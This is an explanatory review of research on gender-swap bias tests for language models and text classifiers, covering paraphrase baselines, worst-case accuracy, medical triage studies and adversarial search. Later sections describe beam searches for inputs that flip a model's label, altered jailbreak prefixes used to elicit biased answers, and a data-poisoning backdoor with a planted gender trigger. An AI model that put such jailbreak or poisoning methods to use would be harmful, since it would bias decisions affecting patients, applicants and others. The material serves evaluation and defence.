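Most of these tests compare how far the output moves but not in which direction, so they can miss a small, consistent bias. Suppose that, in a set of 100 texts, paraphrasing raises the log-odds of 50 by 1 and lowers the other 50 by 1. A gender swap does the same but also lowers every score by 0.3, so half of the texts move by +0.7 and half by −1.3. The average size of the shift is 1.0 in both cases, so comparing average sizes shows no difference. The signed mean is 0 for the paraphrase and −0.3 for the swap, which is about three standard errors from zero and easy to detect.

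Yang and colleagues found a real case of this in Bias in Bios, a set of online biographies. They chose 4,472 biographies of professors and nurses, with equal numbers of men and women in each occupation, and asked Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B which of the two jobs each person had. Their regression used the score of the swapped text minus the score of the matched paraphrase. Changing the person's gender to female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by 0.52 in the smaller model and 0.49 in the larger one. On 1,724 other biographies, the decreases were 0.55 and 0.47.

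For a biography on the borderline, a drop of 0.5 would lower the probability of "professor" from 50% to 38%. But few biographies were on the borderline. The scores typically lay 15 to 20 units from their average, so a shift of half a unit rarely changed the answer. In the larger model, the gender swap flipped only 0.7 percentage points more answers than the paraphrase. In the smaller model, on the second set of biographies, the excess was 0.3 percentage points and not statistically significant. Looking only at flips, someone could have declared the smaller model unbiased, even though its scores shifted in the stereotypical direction.

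This affects how to read the re-analysis of DiscrimEval, the test set that Tamkin and colleagues made at Anthropic. It has 70 decisions, from granting a loan to issuing a visa, in which "yes" is always good for the person. They wrote each decision with every combination of nine ages, three genders and five racial groups, which gave 9,450 prompts, and computed the average log-odds of "yes" relative to a 60-year-old white man. A score of +1 corresponds to a rise in probability from 50% to 73%. Claude 2.0, Anthropic's model at the time, favoured women, non-binary people and people who weren't white, and disfavoured older people.

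Tamkin and colleagues did test the effect of wording by having a language model rewrite the scenarios in six other styles, including bullet points, emotional language and sloppy typing. Emotional language widened the gaps between groups and formal bullet points narrowed them, but their direction stayed the same. The gaps therefore persist when the wording changes for every group. The test doesn't show whether changing the wording for only one group would move its score by as much as the gap, which a paraphrase baseline would measure.

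Yang and colleagues ran that comparison on Llama 3.1. The raw effects resembled Claude's. On the 70B model, the log-odds rose by 0.33 when the man was changed to a woman, by 0.70 when he was changed to a non-binary person, and by 1.00 when "white" was changed to "Black". But none of the 14 contrasts in gender, race and age was significant on either model when compared with the paraphrase.

They describe this as a result about different models, not a contradiction of the original. A second reason for caution is that all of the tests ignored direction. Random sensitivity to wording would raise scores in some scenarios and lower them in others, so it wouldn't easily produce an average shift of a full unit across 70 scenarios, or shifts in the same direction across seven styles of writing. The re-analysis shows that a demographic edit moves Llama's scores about as far as a paraphrase does, but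 it leaves open whether the edit moves them more consistently in one direction.

However, a signed test also needs a baseline, because rewording can shift scores in a consistent direction too. The evidence for this comes from *Q-Pain* (Logé, Dadey and colleagues, 2021), which used 50 descriptions of patients in pain for whom treatment was appropriate. *Q-Pain* varied the patient's race, gender and first name, and recorded the probability that a model would refuse pain medication. GPT-3's average probability of refusal was 26.1% for women and 25.2% for men, with group averages ranging from 24.8% for white men to 26.6% for Black women. The probabilities for Black women were significantly higher than those for men in all four racial groups. But the probability of refusal never exceeded 36.6%, so these differences were well short of changing a decision.

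Yang and colleagues repeated the study with the older GPT-2, in which Logé and colleagues had found that Asian men fared worst. Five of the 28 comparisons between groups were significant, including one in which the probability of refusal was 2.2 points higher for Asian men than for Asian women. The researchers then paraphrased the text for one group in each comparison without changing the patient's race or gender. The paraphrasing significantly changed the average probability of refusal in 18 of the 28 cases, including four of the five in which the demographic difference had been significant.

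These tests show that in GPT-2, a significant average difference between two groups of texts is not enough evidence that race or gender caused it. Because the tests were separate, they don't directly establish that the demographic effects were no larger than the effects of rewording. The biography design is the safest because it keeps the direction of the change and subtracts the effect of paraphrasing.

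### What a null result leaves open

A test that finds no significant difference may have too little data to detect one. On MedQA, the gender swap flipped 0.8 percentage points more of the smaller model's answers than a paraphrase did. The p-value implies a margin of error of roughly 2.6 points, so the true excess could be as high as about 3 points. The triage and DiscrimEval tests had only 100 cases and 70 scenarios, and could have missed larger effects. On one triage question, the 8B model answered yes for 99 of the 100 original cases, so there was almost no variation in its answers with which to measure a flip rate.

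Yang and colleagues checked that their method can find an effect when there is one by swapping the patient's gender and asking whether the patient was male. The 8B model changed its answer in 87% of cases and the 70B model in 96%, far more than after a paraphrase. To check that the method doesn't find an effect where none is expected, they made patients one year older and asked the same question, and the change had almost no effect. In simulations where they set the true size of the effect, divergences detected moderate effects reliably, while flip rates and mutual information usually missed them.

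The paraphrase itself may change the meaning of the case. A "fairly intense" ache might sound a little worse than a "somewhat intense" one, and a doctor could reasonably take that into account. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that no rewording of a medical case is certain to preserve its meaning. If some paraphrases change the correct answer, the baseline is too high, and a real effect of gender has to be larger to stand out.

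Two edits of the same size can also differ in medical relevance. A gender swap changes words that should have no bearing on the diagnosis, while a paraphrase may change the description of a symptom. If both shift the answer equally, the model may simply be sensitive to wording, or it may be giving a pronoun as much weight as the severity of the pain, which would be worrying. A baseline that reworded only medically irrelevant parts of the text would help to separate these interpretations.

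The right baseline also depends on the purpose of the test. Someone who claims that a model discriminates by gender needs to show that changing gender has an effect beyond that of rewording. A hospital that wants consistent decisions has a problem if an irrelevant edit changes 15% of diagnoses, whether or not the edit involves gender. An attacker only needs the swap to work, even if a paraphrase might have worked as well.

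### Template sentences

Matching the number of changed tokens doesn't ensure that the two versions of a text are equally natural. This is a particular concern for tests built from templates, which are sentences with a gap for the name of a group. *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable* (2022) examined whether bias scores stay the same when the templates are reworded without changing their meaning. *Template-Based Probes Are Imperfect Lenses for Counterfactual Bias Evaluation in LLMs* (Kohankhaki, Emerson and colleagues, 2026) argues that the group words themselves can distort the result.

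One study had language models classify template sentences as positive, neutral or negative, and counted how often a model wrongly called a positive or neutral sentence negative. Many models made this error unusually often with sentences about white people, and were less likely to misread those sentences as positive. If the models simply reproduced common prejudices, they should have misread sentences about minorities as negative most often. The pattern appeared in three sets of templates, in models from several families, and with and without extra training on the task.

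Kohankhaki and colleagues suspect the cause is what linguists call markedness. Writers tend to mention a characteristic only when it differs from the default they assume. In American English a "CEO" is often assumed to be a white man, so "female CEO" is more common than "male CEO", and "white CEO" is rare. A template that spells out "white" or "male" therefore produces sentences unlike those the model learned from, and the model may make more mistakes on them for that reason alone.

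Kohankhaki and colleagues also tested six models on templates about gender to see whether the pattern extended beyond race. Sentences about men tended to get more false negative ratings and fewer false positive ones, as the explanation predicts, although the differences were less often statistically significant. These results support the explanation but don't prove it. A direct test would require training a language model from scratch on text that mentions race and gender equally often for every group, which the researchers leave to future work.

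Markedness might also explain part of the DiscrimEval results. The reference person is explicitly a "white male", and Claude 2.0 and Llama 3.1 both favoured almost everyone who differed from him in race or gender. Tamkin and colleagues found that the effects of race and non-binary gender were smaller when a name conveyed the information instead of an explicit label. Markedness could explain this, but so could the fact that names are weaker evidence of race or gender. Tamkin and colleagues suggest other possible causes of the overall results, such as training against racism and sexism that made the model favour some groups in general.

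This problem should affect pronoun swaps less. An English writer who refers to a CEO by pronoun usually has to choose "he" or "she", so indicating the CEO's gender isn't unusual. The risk is greatest when the swap changes an adjective, as in "a male nurse" and "a female nurse". Kohankhaki and colleagues suggest adding a version with no adjective. If "a nurse" and "a female nurse" get the same score and only "a male nurse" stands out, the rarity of the phrase may be the reason. But the version without the adjective doesn't represent one gender, since readers and models may interpret it as a woman in some sentences and a man in others.

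## Searching for inputs on which the swap changes the answer

A tester measures the flip rate on a set of texts fixed in advance, but an attacker can choose a text and keep editing it until the pronoun swap changes the model's answer.

### Who might use a swap, and what they gain

The possible attackers differ in what they can edit and what they can observe:

| Attacker | Can edit | Can observe | Gains |
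|---|---|---|---|
| Job applicant facing an automated screen | Their own cover letter or biography | Usually one acceptance or rejection | An interview |
| Poster facing a moderation filter | The whole post, many times | Whether the post stays up | An abusive post that the filter misses |
| Author of a reference or review | The text about someone else | Often nothing | A better or worse result for that person |
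| Contributor of training data | Some of the texts a classifier learns from | The finished classifier's decisions | A planted error to use later |

A pronoun is easy to change, but changing it isn't always useful. A cover letter in the first person may contain no gendered words to swap. An applicant who writes "he" when the truth is "she" makes a false statement that an interviewer will probably notice. Swapping the pronouns in a post that insults women makes it insult men, which may not be what its author wanted. These limits matter less to someone who leaves the pronoun alone and edits the words around it. If a filter is more lenient towards "she" than "he" in some sentences, a poster can reword a message about a woman to match one of those sentences.

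De-Arteaga and colleagues found women's biographies that a classifier labelled correctly only after the pronouns were swapped. If an employer screened applicants with such a classifier, a woman who swapped her pronouns might be correcting its mistake, but applicants could still manipulate the result.

How an attacker searches depends on what they can observe. Someone who sees only the final decision has to try variants until one changes it. Someone who sees a probability can tell which edits bring the text closer to the cut-off and build on those. An attacker with a private copy of the model can test thousands of variants and submit only the one that works.

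An attacker may also find a more effective edit than a gender swap. An applicant, for example, could describe the same record more favourably. In *When Names Change Verdicts*, Basu and Chakraborty tested 11 language models on 3,000 short descriptions of high-stakes decisions. They report an average bias of 5.8% from swapping credentials or prestige, and 5.0% from restating a case more positively or negatively.

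Much of the evidence on such attacks comes from experiments on film reviews. Zhang and colleagues attacked review classifiers they had trained themselves, as did Yavuz and Gursoy (2024) in *Injecting Bias into Text Classification Models using Backdoor Attacks*. Neither study documents a real applicant or poster who used a gender swap to change a decision, so neither shows how often people do this in practice.

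### Why a low average doesn't protect

*Automatic Counterfactual Augmentation for Robust Text Classification Based on Word-Group Search* includes a swap test on two collections of tweets. The classifier was BERT, a language model from 2018, trained to detect offensive or toxic tweets. Replacing a gender word with its opposite left the classification unchanged for 99.1% of the tweets containing such a word in one collection and 99.0% in the other.

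If a platform filtered a million such posts a day, the filter's decision would still depend on the gender word for roughly 9,000 of them, and an attacker needs only one. If each rewording of a message had an independent 1% chance of being a text on which the swap works, an attacker who tried 100 rewordings would have a 63% chance of finding at least one, and 300 rewordings would raise that to 95%.

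Real rewordings are not independent. A message that the classifier rates as 98% likely to be toxic will probably stay above the cut-off after any light edit. But an attacker can concentrate on messages near the cut-off, where a small shift in the rating is enough to change the answer.

A signed average near zero offers even less protection, because opposite effects cancel in it, while an attacker simply uses whichever pronoun works.

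### Worst-case accuracy in HELM

One way to make a benchmark stricter is to give a model credit for a test item only if it is right on every version of that item. Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022), in *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, used this worst-case accuracy to compare 30 language models from 12 organisations. For n test items xᵢ with correct answers yᵢ, it is

(1/n) · Σᵢ min_{t ∈ T} s(f(t(xᵢ)), yᵢ)

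where T is the set of edits, including no edit at all, f is the model, and s is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

Suppose a model reads 100 patient notes in a "he" and a "she" version. It is wrong on both versions of five notes, wrong only on the "he" version of another five, and wrong only on the "she" version of five more. Its accuracy is 90% for both men and women, so comparing the two groups shows no problem. Its worst-case accuracy is 85%, because it fails on at least one version of 15 notes. The flip rate is 10%. Unlike the flip rate, worst-case accuracy requires an answer key.

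The benchmark, HELM, applied this measure separately to robustness and fairness. The robustness edits were typos, changed capitals and similar noise. For fairness, the researchers replaced words for gender and race with alternatives from fixed lists, and rewrote Standard American English as African American English. They treated gender as binary. They used these edits only for classification, question answering and document search, because they doubted the edits would be valid tests for summaries.

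More accurate models usually had higher worst-case accuracy. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 came first in accuracy, robustness and fairness, although on some tasks the most accurate model was not the fairest. Liang and colleagues were surprised by how closely fairness followed accuracy, since several earlier studies had found a trade-off. They think their way of measuring fairness partly explains this. An item that a model gets wrong in its original form also counts as wrong in the worst case, so a model's fairness score cannot exceed its accuracy.

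On film reviews, many models lost little accuracy under the fairness edits. The steepest losses came from the robustness edits, which cut one model's accuracy on questions about stories from 72.6% to 38.9%. HELM's overall fairness score combines gender with race and dialect, so it doesn't show how much of any loss came from a gender swap. Models with higher fairness scores tended to mention men and women less evenly in the text they wrote, a bias that worst-case accuracy doesn't measure.

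"Worst case" in HELM means the worst of a short, fixed list of edits, whereas an attacker would adapt each attempt to the result of the last. Liang and colleagues considered such a search infeasible for their evaluation, which already required 17 million queries. HELM's scores are therefore optimistic estimates of how a model would do against such an attacker. The models it evaluated are also long out of date.

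Li, Zhao and colleagues (2023) used both measures in *CLEVA*, a benchmark of Chinese language models. The cost of the edited items limited which of the 23 models they could test this way. Most models ranked differently on fairness than on accuracy, but this may have little to do with social groups. One of the fairness edits converted simplified Chinese characters to traditional ones, which were rare in many of the models' training data.

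### Double perturbation

Zhang and colleagues' double perturbation method looks for failures on sentences that differ from a test sentence by only a few words. For the pair "he" and "she", it works as follows:

1. Take a test sentence that contains "he".
2. Hide one of the other words, and have a masked language model, which predicts missing words, suggest replacements. Keep at most 20, and drop any that are less than about a twentieth as likely as the best one. Do the same for each position in the sentence.
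3. Repeat the process on the new sentences, up to a limit of k changed words.
4. In every resulting sentence, replace "he" with "she" and compare the classifier's two outputs.

The new sentences don't have to mean the same as the original, because the method compares each new sentence only with its own swapped version. For gender pairs, Zhang and colleagues also stopped the language model from adding other gendered words, because those words could have changed whom "he" or "she" referred to.

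The number of sentences grows quickly as more words are replaced. If 20 positions each have 20 possible replacements, a sentence has 400 variants that differ from it by one word, and each of these has hundreds of its own. Zhang and colleagues used the method both to search for a single failure and to estimate an average.

#### Looking for one failure

Zhang and colleagues searched for single failures using synonyms, not gender words. They took 872 sentences from film reviews and looked for sentences close to them on which replacing one word with a synonym would flip the classifier's label. In one successful attack, the original review called a film charming and "sometimes" affecting, and replacing "sometimes" with "often" left the label unchanged. After the search changed "affecting" to "painful", the same replacement flipped the label from negative to positive.

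For distances of up to two words, they could check every variant. For up to six, they used a beam search, which keeps only the most promising candidates. Let f_max be the higher of the two probabilities for a sentence and its synonym copy, and f_min the lower. The search tries to minimise

L = −log(1 − f_min) − log(f_max)

which pushes one probability towards 1 and the other towards 0. With natural logarithms, probabilities of 0.70 and 0.60 give a loss of 1.27, and both versions count as positive. Probabilities of 0.70 and 0.40 give 0.87, and the label flips. In each round the search keeps the 20 sentences with the lowest loss, and it stops as soon as it finds a flip.

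The most striking results came from models that had already gone through training designed to resist synonym attacks. The table compares a conventional attack, which replaces words in the test sentence with synonyms, with the beam search over nearby sentences:

| Robustly trained model | Conventional attack succeeds | Beam search finds a nearby failure |
|---|---|---|
| Bag-of-words | 28% | 88.4% |
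| Convolutional network | 23% | 96.0% |
| LSTM (a network that reads words in order) | 24% | 77.5% |
| Transformer | 56% | 96.2% |

The two columns measure different things, since the beam search may change the meaning of the sentence before it applies the synonym. The search usually had to change only one or two words. Changing words at random found failures for only 15% to 25% of the sentences, so the search accounts for most of the successes. Robust training protected the test sentences much better than their neighbours.

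Some of the failures are not genuine, because the synonym changes the sentiment. Zhang and colleagues had people judge the sentiment of 100 successful attacks, and the synonym left it unchanged in 71%, compared with 85% for the original sentences. If the same share applies to the convolutional network and the Transformer, roughly two-thirds of the test sentences would still have a genuine failure nearby.

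Zhang and colleagues did not run this search with gender words, so the 96% does not measure gender bias. But in some of the sentences they print to illustrate their gender experiment, the swap does change the label. One review called the lead "out of their depth", and the classifier rated it 95% negative with "actor" and 94% negative with "actress". With "their" changed to "creative", it rated the review 56% negative with "actor" and 55% positive with "actress". In another review, of a romantic comedy, changing one word made the label depend on whether the text said "boy" or "girl". An attacker could use the same beam search on gender pairs to look for such sentences, but the study doesn't show how often they would find one.

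#### Averaging over many sentences

For gender, Zhang and colleagues averaged the signed difference in the probability of a positive verdict over all the generated sentences. A positive value means the classifier favours the female word.

To test whether the method could reveal a hidden bias, the researchers chose 34 sentences on which swapping a gender word moved the probability by less than half a percentage point. Five of these contained the pair "he" and "she". The researchers changed up to three words in each sentence and sampled about 2.3 million of the possible results. The classifier, an ordinary LSTM, looked almost unbiased on the original 34 sentences, but on the new ones most female words led to more positive predictions than their male counterparts. The full test set showed the same tendency, which suggests that the method revealed a real bias rather than creating one.

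The average shift slightly favoured "actor" on the original sentences but "actress" on the expanded set. The original average came from only two sentences, compared with 141,780 in the expanded set, and each shifted by less than half a percentage point, so even its sign was unreliable. Strongly worded reviews also leave little room for the probability to change. The review with the actor out of their depth already had about a 95% probability of being negative. Some of its variants were much closer to 50%, and for those, the word "actress" could raise the probability of a positive verdict by ten percentage points or more.

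However, the 141,780 sentences are not independent evidence, since they all derive from the same two reviews. Many are also odd, such as one about an actor "out of production depth". The average describes how the classifier behaves on variants of those two reviews, which may differ from its behaviour on reviews written by people.

A word's second meaning can also distort the average. When Zhang and colleagues replaced "gay" with "straight", the verdicts became more negative. They traced this to the phrase "straight to video", a common put-down for films. Nouns might have the same problem, though "he" and "she" don't.

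### Certifying a language model

A failed search doesn't prove that there is nothing to find, because a better search might succeed. Certified training can guarantee that no substitution from a stated set changes a classifier's label, but the tools for checking such guarantees need access to the model's internal values and do not scale to large language models. Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs*, settle for a statistical guarantee that needs only the model's answers. They bound the probability

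Pr_{P ∼ Δ} [D(L(P₁), …, L(Pₛ)) = 0]

where P is a set of prompts that differ only in the group they mention, Δ is the distribution from which the tester draws such sets, L is the language model, and D is a program that returns 0 if the answers show no bias and 1 if they do.

In the gender experiment, each set contained two prompts that asked the model to complete the same sentence about a profession, once for a man and once for a woman. The researchers put the same random prefix in front of both prompts, collected the answers and ran the bias detector on them. They did this 50 times for each of 250 sentences. They then used a standard formula, the Clopper–Pearson interval, to calculate lower and upper bounds on the probability of an unbiased result, with 95% confidence.

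Even if all 50 results are unbiased, the interval's lower bound is 0.025^(1/50), or 93%, so the certificate cannot rule out biased answers for up to 7% of prefixes. Raising the lower bound to 99% would take about 370 draws, all of them unbiased.

Chaudhary and colleagues used several kinds of prefix. Some were random strings of tokens. Others were altered versions of known jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model ignore its safety training. The table gives the average bounds over the 250 sentences:

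| Model | Unbiased with no prefix | Bounds with random text | Bounds with altered jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 100% | 92–100% | 22–42% |
| GPT-3.5 | 99.5% | 92–100% | 44–67% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 99.2% | 92–100% | 60–83% |
| GPT-4 | 99.8% | 92–100% | 80–96% |
| Llama 2 13B | 99.8% | 93–100% | 91–100% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.6% | 93–100% | 92–100% |

Without a prefix, all the models looked almost free of bias. With altered jailbreaks, Mistral gave biased answers more than half the time. Testing variations of an attack can reveal bias that the original misses. With the best-known jailbreak in its original form, 99.9% of GPT-4's results were unbiased, but altered versions lowered the bounds to 80–96%. The bias sometimes disadvantaged men. Given a sentence about office automation, GPT-4 disparaged men, while Mistral and Gemini disparaged women.

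The researchers had added text to the jailbreak that encouraged gender bias, so these figures are poor evidence of how the models would respond to a man and a woman who asked an ordinary question. The bias detector also agreed with human judges in only 76% of cases, and the bounds account for sampling error but not for the detector's mistakes. Refusals counted as unbiased, which improved some models' results.

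The certificate also covers average behaviour over randomly drawn prefixes. An attacker can choose the worst prefix, so even a model with a lower bound of 93% may fail every time once the attacker has found one that works. The average is more useful to a hospital that isn't expecting an attack. The hospital could draw invariant patient notes at random, swap the gender words and count the changed decisions. If none of 50 decisions changed, it could be 95% confident that the flip rate was below about 7%, but only for notes like those it sampled.

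### Planted gender triggers

Someone who can influence the training data can create a failure instead of searching for one. In a backdoor attack, an attacker adds or alters training examples so that the trained model behaves normally until a particular word or phrase, the trigger, appears. Yavuz and Gursoy used this method to plant a gender bias. They altered some of the film reviews in a training set so that classifiers would associate a phrase praising a male actor with negative reviews.

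On both of the study's review collections, altering 3% of the training reviews made BERT and a similar model, RoBERTa, label every positive test review that contained the phrase as negative. Accuracy on ordinary reviews fell by less than one percentage point, so a routine accuracy check would probably not have revealed the attack. An LSTM was just as vulnerable on one collection, but on the other the attack never worked, even with 15% of the reviews altered. Simpler models were less vulnerable when few reviews were altered.

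The perfect success rates probably come from testing the trigger on only 33 positive reviews, since almost all the rates that Yavuz and Gursoy report are multiples of 1/33.

An average swap test would probably miss this kind of backdoor, because ordinary reviews don't contain the trigger. Yavuz and Gursoy left testing defences to future work, but they had a program paraphrase the test reviews after adding the trigger phrase, to see whether the classifiers had learned more than its exact wording. With 3% of the training data altered, paraphrasing lowered the attack's success rate on BERT and RoBERTa from 100% to between 1% and 20%. Paraphrasing every incoming text might therefore weaken such an attack, but the attack still succeeded every time on the LSTM that had been vulnerable. It also often worked when they replaced the key adjective with a related one.

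It is also unclear how much of the planted bias concerned gender. The trigger combined a masculine pronoun with praise for an actor, and Yavuz and Gursoy did not test the same phrase about a woman. The classifiers may have learned to react to the praise regardless of the pronoun. Adding the phrase and its gender-swapped copy to the same reviews would show whether the pronoun mattered.

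## Results of swap tests in medicine and social care

Hospitals are trying out language models to judge how urgently patients need care, and care services in the US and UK use them to write and summarise records. Researchers have tested both uses with gender swaps. The swaps often change the models' answers, but in many cases edits unrelated to gender change them about as often.

### Emergency triage

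Most US emergency departments sort patients with the Emergency Severity Index, which runs from 1 (needs resuscitation) to 5 (not urgent). *EQUITRIAGE* asked five models to assign a level to short case descriptions built from real visits to a Boston hospital between 2011 and 2019. The researchers excluded obstetric cases and did not swap 22 others with sex-linked complaints, such as testicular or ovarian problems. They changed both the gender and the first name in the remaining 9,346 cases.

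Each model answered once per text at temperature 0, where it always picks the most probable next token and so should give the same answer every time. In the table, the F/M ratio is the number of flips in which the female version was rated less urgent, divided by the number in which the male version was. The last column gives the same imbalance as a share of all pairs, calculated from the flip rate and the ratio.

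| Model | Flips after swap | Flips between identical texts | F/M ratio (95% interval) | Net shift against women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% | 11.9% | 2.15 (1.90–2.44) | 4.4 points |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11.7% | 0.5% | 1.34 (1.19–1.52) | 1.7 points |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 9.9% | 4.8% | 1.11 (0.98–1.27) | 0.5 points |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 12.7% | 13.5% | 0.92 (0.82–1.03) | −0.5 points |
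| Nemotron 3 Super | 43.8% | 63.5% | 0.92 (0.87–0.98) | −1.8 points |

The researchers had decided in advance to attribute flip rates below 5% to random variation. All five models exceeded that limit, and *EQUITRIAGE* concludes that all five are sensitive to gender. The "identical texts" column casts doubt on this conclusion for three of them. It comes from a condition meant to test blinding, in which the researchers removed the name, age and gender from both texts of each pair. This made the two texts identical, so any flip means the model answered the same question differently on two occasions, which can happen even at temperature 0. DeepSeek, Mistral and Nemotron flipped at least about as often on identical texts as after the gender swap.

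The comparison is imperfect because a model may be less certain, and its answers less stable, when the text omits the patient's age. Running each full text twice would show how often answers change without an edit, but the researchers did this only for Gemini, which changed 2 of 499 answers (0.4%). Gemini's flips after the swap are therefore a response to the edit, and about half of GPT-4.1 Nano's probably are too.

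DeepSeek rated the female version less urgent in about 8.2% of pairs and the male version less urgent in 3.8%. Random variation should affect both versions equally often, so it can't explain this F/M ratio. Mistral had a similar flip rate but no clear direction, so flip rates alone don't show this difference between the two models.

#### Chest pain and age

The imbalance was greatest for chest pain. DeepSeek rated the woman less urgent in 91 of its flips in that category and the man less urgent in 10. Gemini's corresponding ratio was 4.83. The ratios for psychiatric cases were only 1.45 and 1.20, although the researchers had expected a similar imbalance there.

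The correct urgency rating may differ between the man and the woman in some of these pairs. Heart attacks are more common in men than in women of the same age, so there is a statistical reason for a model to rate a man's chest pain as more urgent. But emergency departments have a record of underestimating heart attacks in women, and giving women lower priority for the same symptoms and vital signs would continue it. For abdominal pain, there is a statistical reason to rate a younger woman as more urgent, since she might have an ectopic pregnancy. DeepSeek nevertheless rated the woman as less urgent 2.41 times as often as the man.

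Gemini's ratio rose with the patient's age, from 0.91 for patients under 45 to 2.13 for those aged 65 and over. *EQUITRIAGE* notes that among real heart attack patients, the gap in death rates between women and men is widest in the young. An audit that looked for bias only in young patients, because human care is known to be worst there, would have missed Gemini's bias.

#### Separating the name from the gender

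To find out which part of the edit mattered, the researchers repeated the test on DeepSeek and Gemini, once changing only the gender words and once replacing only the name with another of the same gender and race.

For DeepSeek, changing only the gender words flipped 11.0% of answers, with an F/M ratio of 1.57. Changing only the name flipped 9.9%, with a ratio of 1.02. The name change is the study's closest equivalent to a rewording control, because it is a small edit that doesn't change the patient's gender. It flipped almost as many answers as the gender words did, but in no consistent direction. DeepSeek's bias is therefore a small, consistent shift on top of considerable general instability. Changing both gave the highest ratio, 2.15, possibly because a matching name makes the patient's gender more prominent.

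The Gemini results are harder to interpret. Changing only the gender words flipped 19.2% of its answers and changing only the name flipped 18.5%, but changing both flipped 11.7%. *EQUITRIAGE* suggests that a name that fits the stated gender steadies the model's predictions. The difference could also come from the cloud service, because the gender-only and name-only tests ran on a different one from the original answers. If the two services sometimes answer the same text differently, both tests would show extra flips. This explanation fits a third test on the second service, which removed the name and gender but kept the age and flipped 18.0%.

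#### Instructions to be fair

Telling a model to ignore demographics did not reliably help. With that instruction, Gemini's F/M ratio fell from 1.34 to 1.10, but DeepSeek's barely changed (2.15 to 2.12). Flip rates rose from 12.7% to 34.3% for Mistral and from 9.9% to 38.1% for GPT-4.1 Nano. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised the flip rates of four models and made Gemini assign the most urgent level to 93% of patients. The increases in flip rates may have little to do with gender, because the researchers did not measure how often the models changed their answers to identical texts under the new instructions.

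#### What a lower level could mean

Patients given a less urgent level generally wait longer, which could be dangerous for someone having a heart attack. But *EQUITRIAGE* did not establish which of the two levels was right in each flipped pair, or whether any patient would have been harmed. The models matched the level the hospital recorded in only 35% to 44% of cases, and the descriptions lacked things a triage nurse would notice, such as how the patient looks and breathes.

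A hospital could also miss this bias with a standard check. Among patients DeepSeek assigned the same level, women and men had been admitted to hospital at rates that differed by at most 1.3 percentage points. A model can pass this check, or have equal error rates, and still fail a swap test.

### Doctors and models on the same cases

Doctors also disagree with each other, so a model's flip rate is easier to interpret when compared with theirs. In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina and colleagues collected three doctors' answers for each version of 671 cases, including Reddit posts, questions from cancer patients and exam cases. Before swapping, they removed cases that mentioned pregnancy, sex-specific organs or similar terms. They treated the doctors' majority answer on the original text as correct. Five models answered each question three times, and the study used each model's majority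 answer.

After the gender swap, the doctors' accuracy fell by 2.2 to 2.4 percentage points, depending on the question. The swap's real effect was probably even smaller, because each doctor's own vote helped decide what counted as correct on the original texts, which raised the starting score.

A swap might also have changed what a case called for. Gourabathina and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis on cases where the majority of doctors gave the same answer before and after. The table shows accuracy on those cases, with the original text first and the gender-swapped text second:

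| | Manage at home? | Come in? | Test or referral? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 92.1% → 92.8% | 96.5% → 96.4% | 94.7% → 94.8% |
| GPT-4o | 92.8% → 92.8% | 98.2% → 95.2% | 95.5% → 94.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 92.1% → 88.3% | 90.7% → 88.7% | 90.1% → 88.1% |
| MedGemma 27B | 77.6% → 74.7% | 70.5% → 71.9% | 74.5% → 73.6% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 85.3% → 82.3% | 94.5% → 80.7% | 92.8% → 81.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 71.2% → 71.2% | 83.9% → 60.8% | 80.0% → 61.3% |

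The doctors look steady in this table partly because the study kept only cases on which their majority had not changed. For the gender swap, this removed about 10% of cases on whether the patient should come in and 23% on whether the patient could manage at home. Taken at face value, these percentages are how often the doctors' majority changed with the swap, and they are not small. Different doctors read the two versions and would sometimes have disagreed about identical texts, so the percentages do not show that the doctors were biased, but they weaken the study's conclusion that models are more sensitive to gender than doctors are.

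Equal accuracy, such as GPT-4o's 92.8% on home management both times, can also hide flips in opposite directions.

The study included no matched paraphrase, but its other edits suggest that the largest drops have little to do with gender. DeepSeek-R1 lost 21 to 24 points on whether the patient should come in under each of four edits: swapping the patient's gender, removing it, making the message more colourful and making it more hesitant. Qwen lost 14 to 20 points under the same edits. Either these two models do worse after almost any rewriting, or something else differed between their runs on the original and edited texts. GPT-4o lost 3 points after the gender swap and 8 to 9 after the changes of tone.

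#### No clear direction

Gourabathina and colleagues also compared accuracy on cases originally about women with accuracy on cases originally about men. Most of the gaps were not significant. MedGemma was 8.5 points less accurate for women when judging whether patients should come in, which they describe as a female disadvantage. After the swap, when the same cases described men, it was still 5.5 points less accurate on them. If the gender words had caused the gap, the swap should have reversed it. More likely, the women's cases were harder for MedGemma for some other reason.

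Most of the models recommended unnecessary care more often than the doctors did, and this tendency often grew after the edits, which would mean needless visits and tests for patients. Other recommendations changed in the opposite direction, which would delay care that patients needed. The results do not show that the words "he" and "she" would consistently leave either sex worse off.

### Gender swaps next to typos

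An earlier study, *The Medium is the Message* (Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues, 2025), compared gender swaps with non-demographic edits to patient messages. It tested nine changes in all. Two swapped or removed the patient's gender, two made the tone uncertain or colourful, and five were mechanical, such as adding typos, extra spaces or exclamation marks. After removing cases where gender was medically relevant, the study used 61 questions from cancer patients and 147 Reddit posts.

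GPT-4, two Llama 3 models and the medical model Palmyra-Med wrote advice in free text. Another copy of Llama 3 then extracted the answers to the same three questions about home management, visits and tests. Because the models' replies were partly random, Gourabathina and colleagues also reran the original messages and subtracted the changes that occurred without any edit.

The gender swap changed recommendations about whether patients could manage at home 7.8 percentage points more often than a repeat run did. Removing gender added 7.4 points, typos 7.0, exclamation marks 6.8 and extra spaces 6.4. Colourful language had the largest effect, at 12.9 points. The margins of error were around three points for most edits, so the 0.8-point gap between the gender swap and typos is too small to show a real difference. On the other two questions, the gender swap added only 1.7 and 2.7 points.

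These mechanical edits are a useful comparison but not a matched control. The typo program altered 3% of the characters, which can affect many more words than changing "28F" to "28M". But the swap sometimes changed the gender of people other than the patient. In one Reddit post about a seizure, the patient's boyfriend became a girlfriend and a nurse practitioner changed from "she" to "he".

The same pattern appeared in a test of diagnosis on exam-style cases. Accuracy fell by 7.7 points after a gender swap, 7.0 after typos and 8.0 when the whole text was in capitals. In a simulated conversation between a patient and a doctor, the corresponding drops were 7.4, 6.5 and 8.0.

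#### Less care, but for whom?

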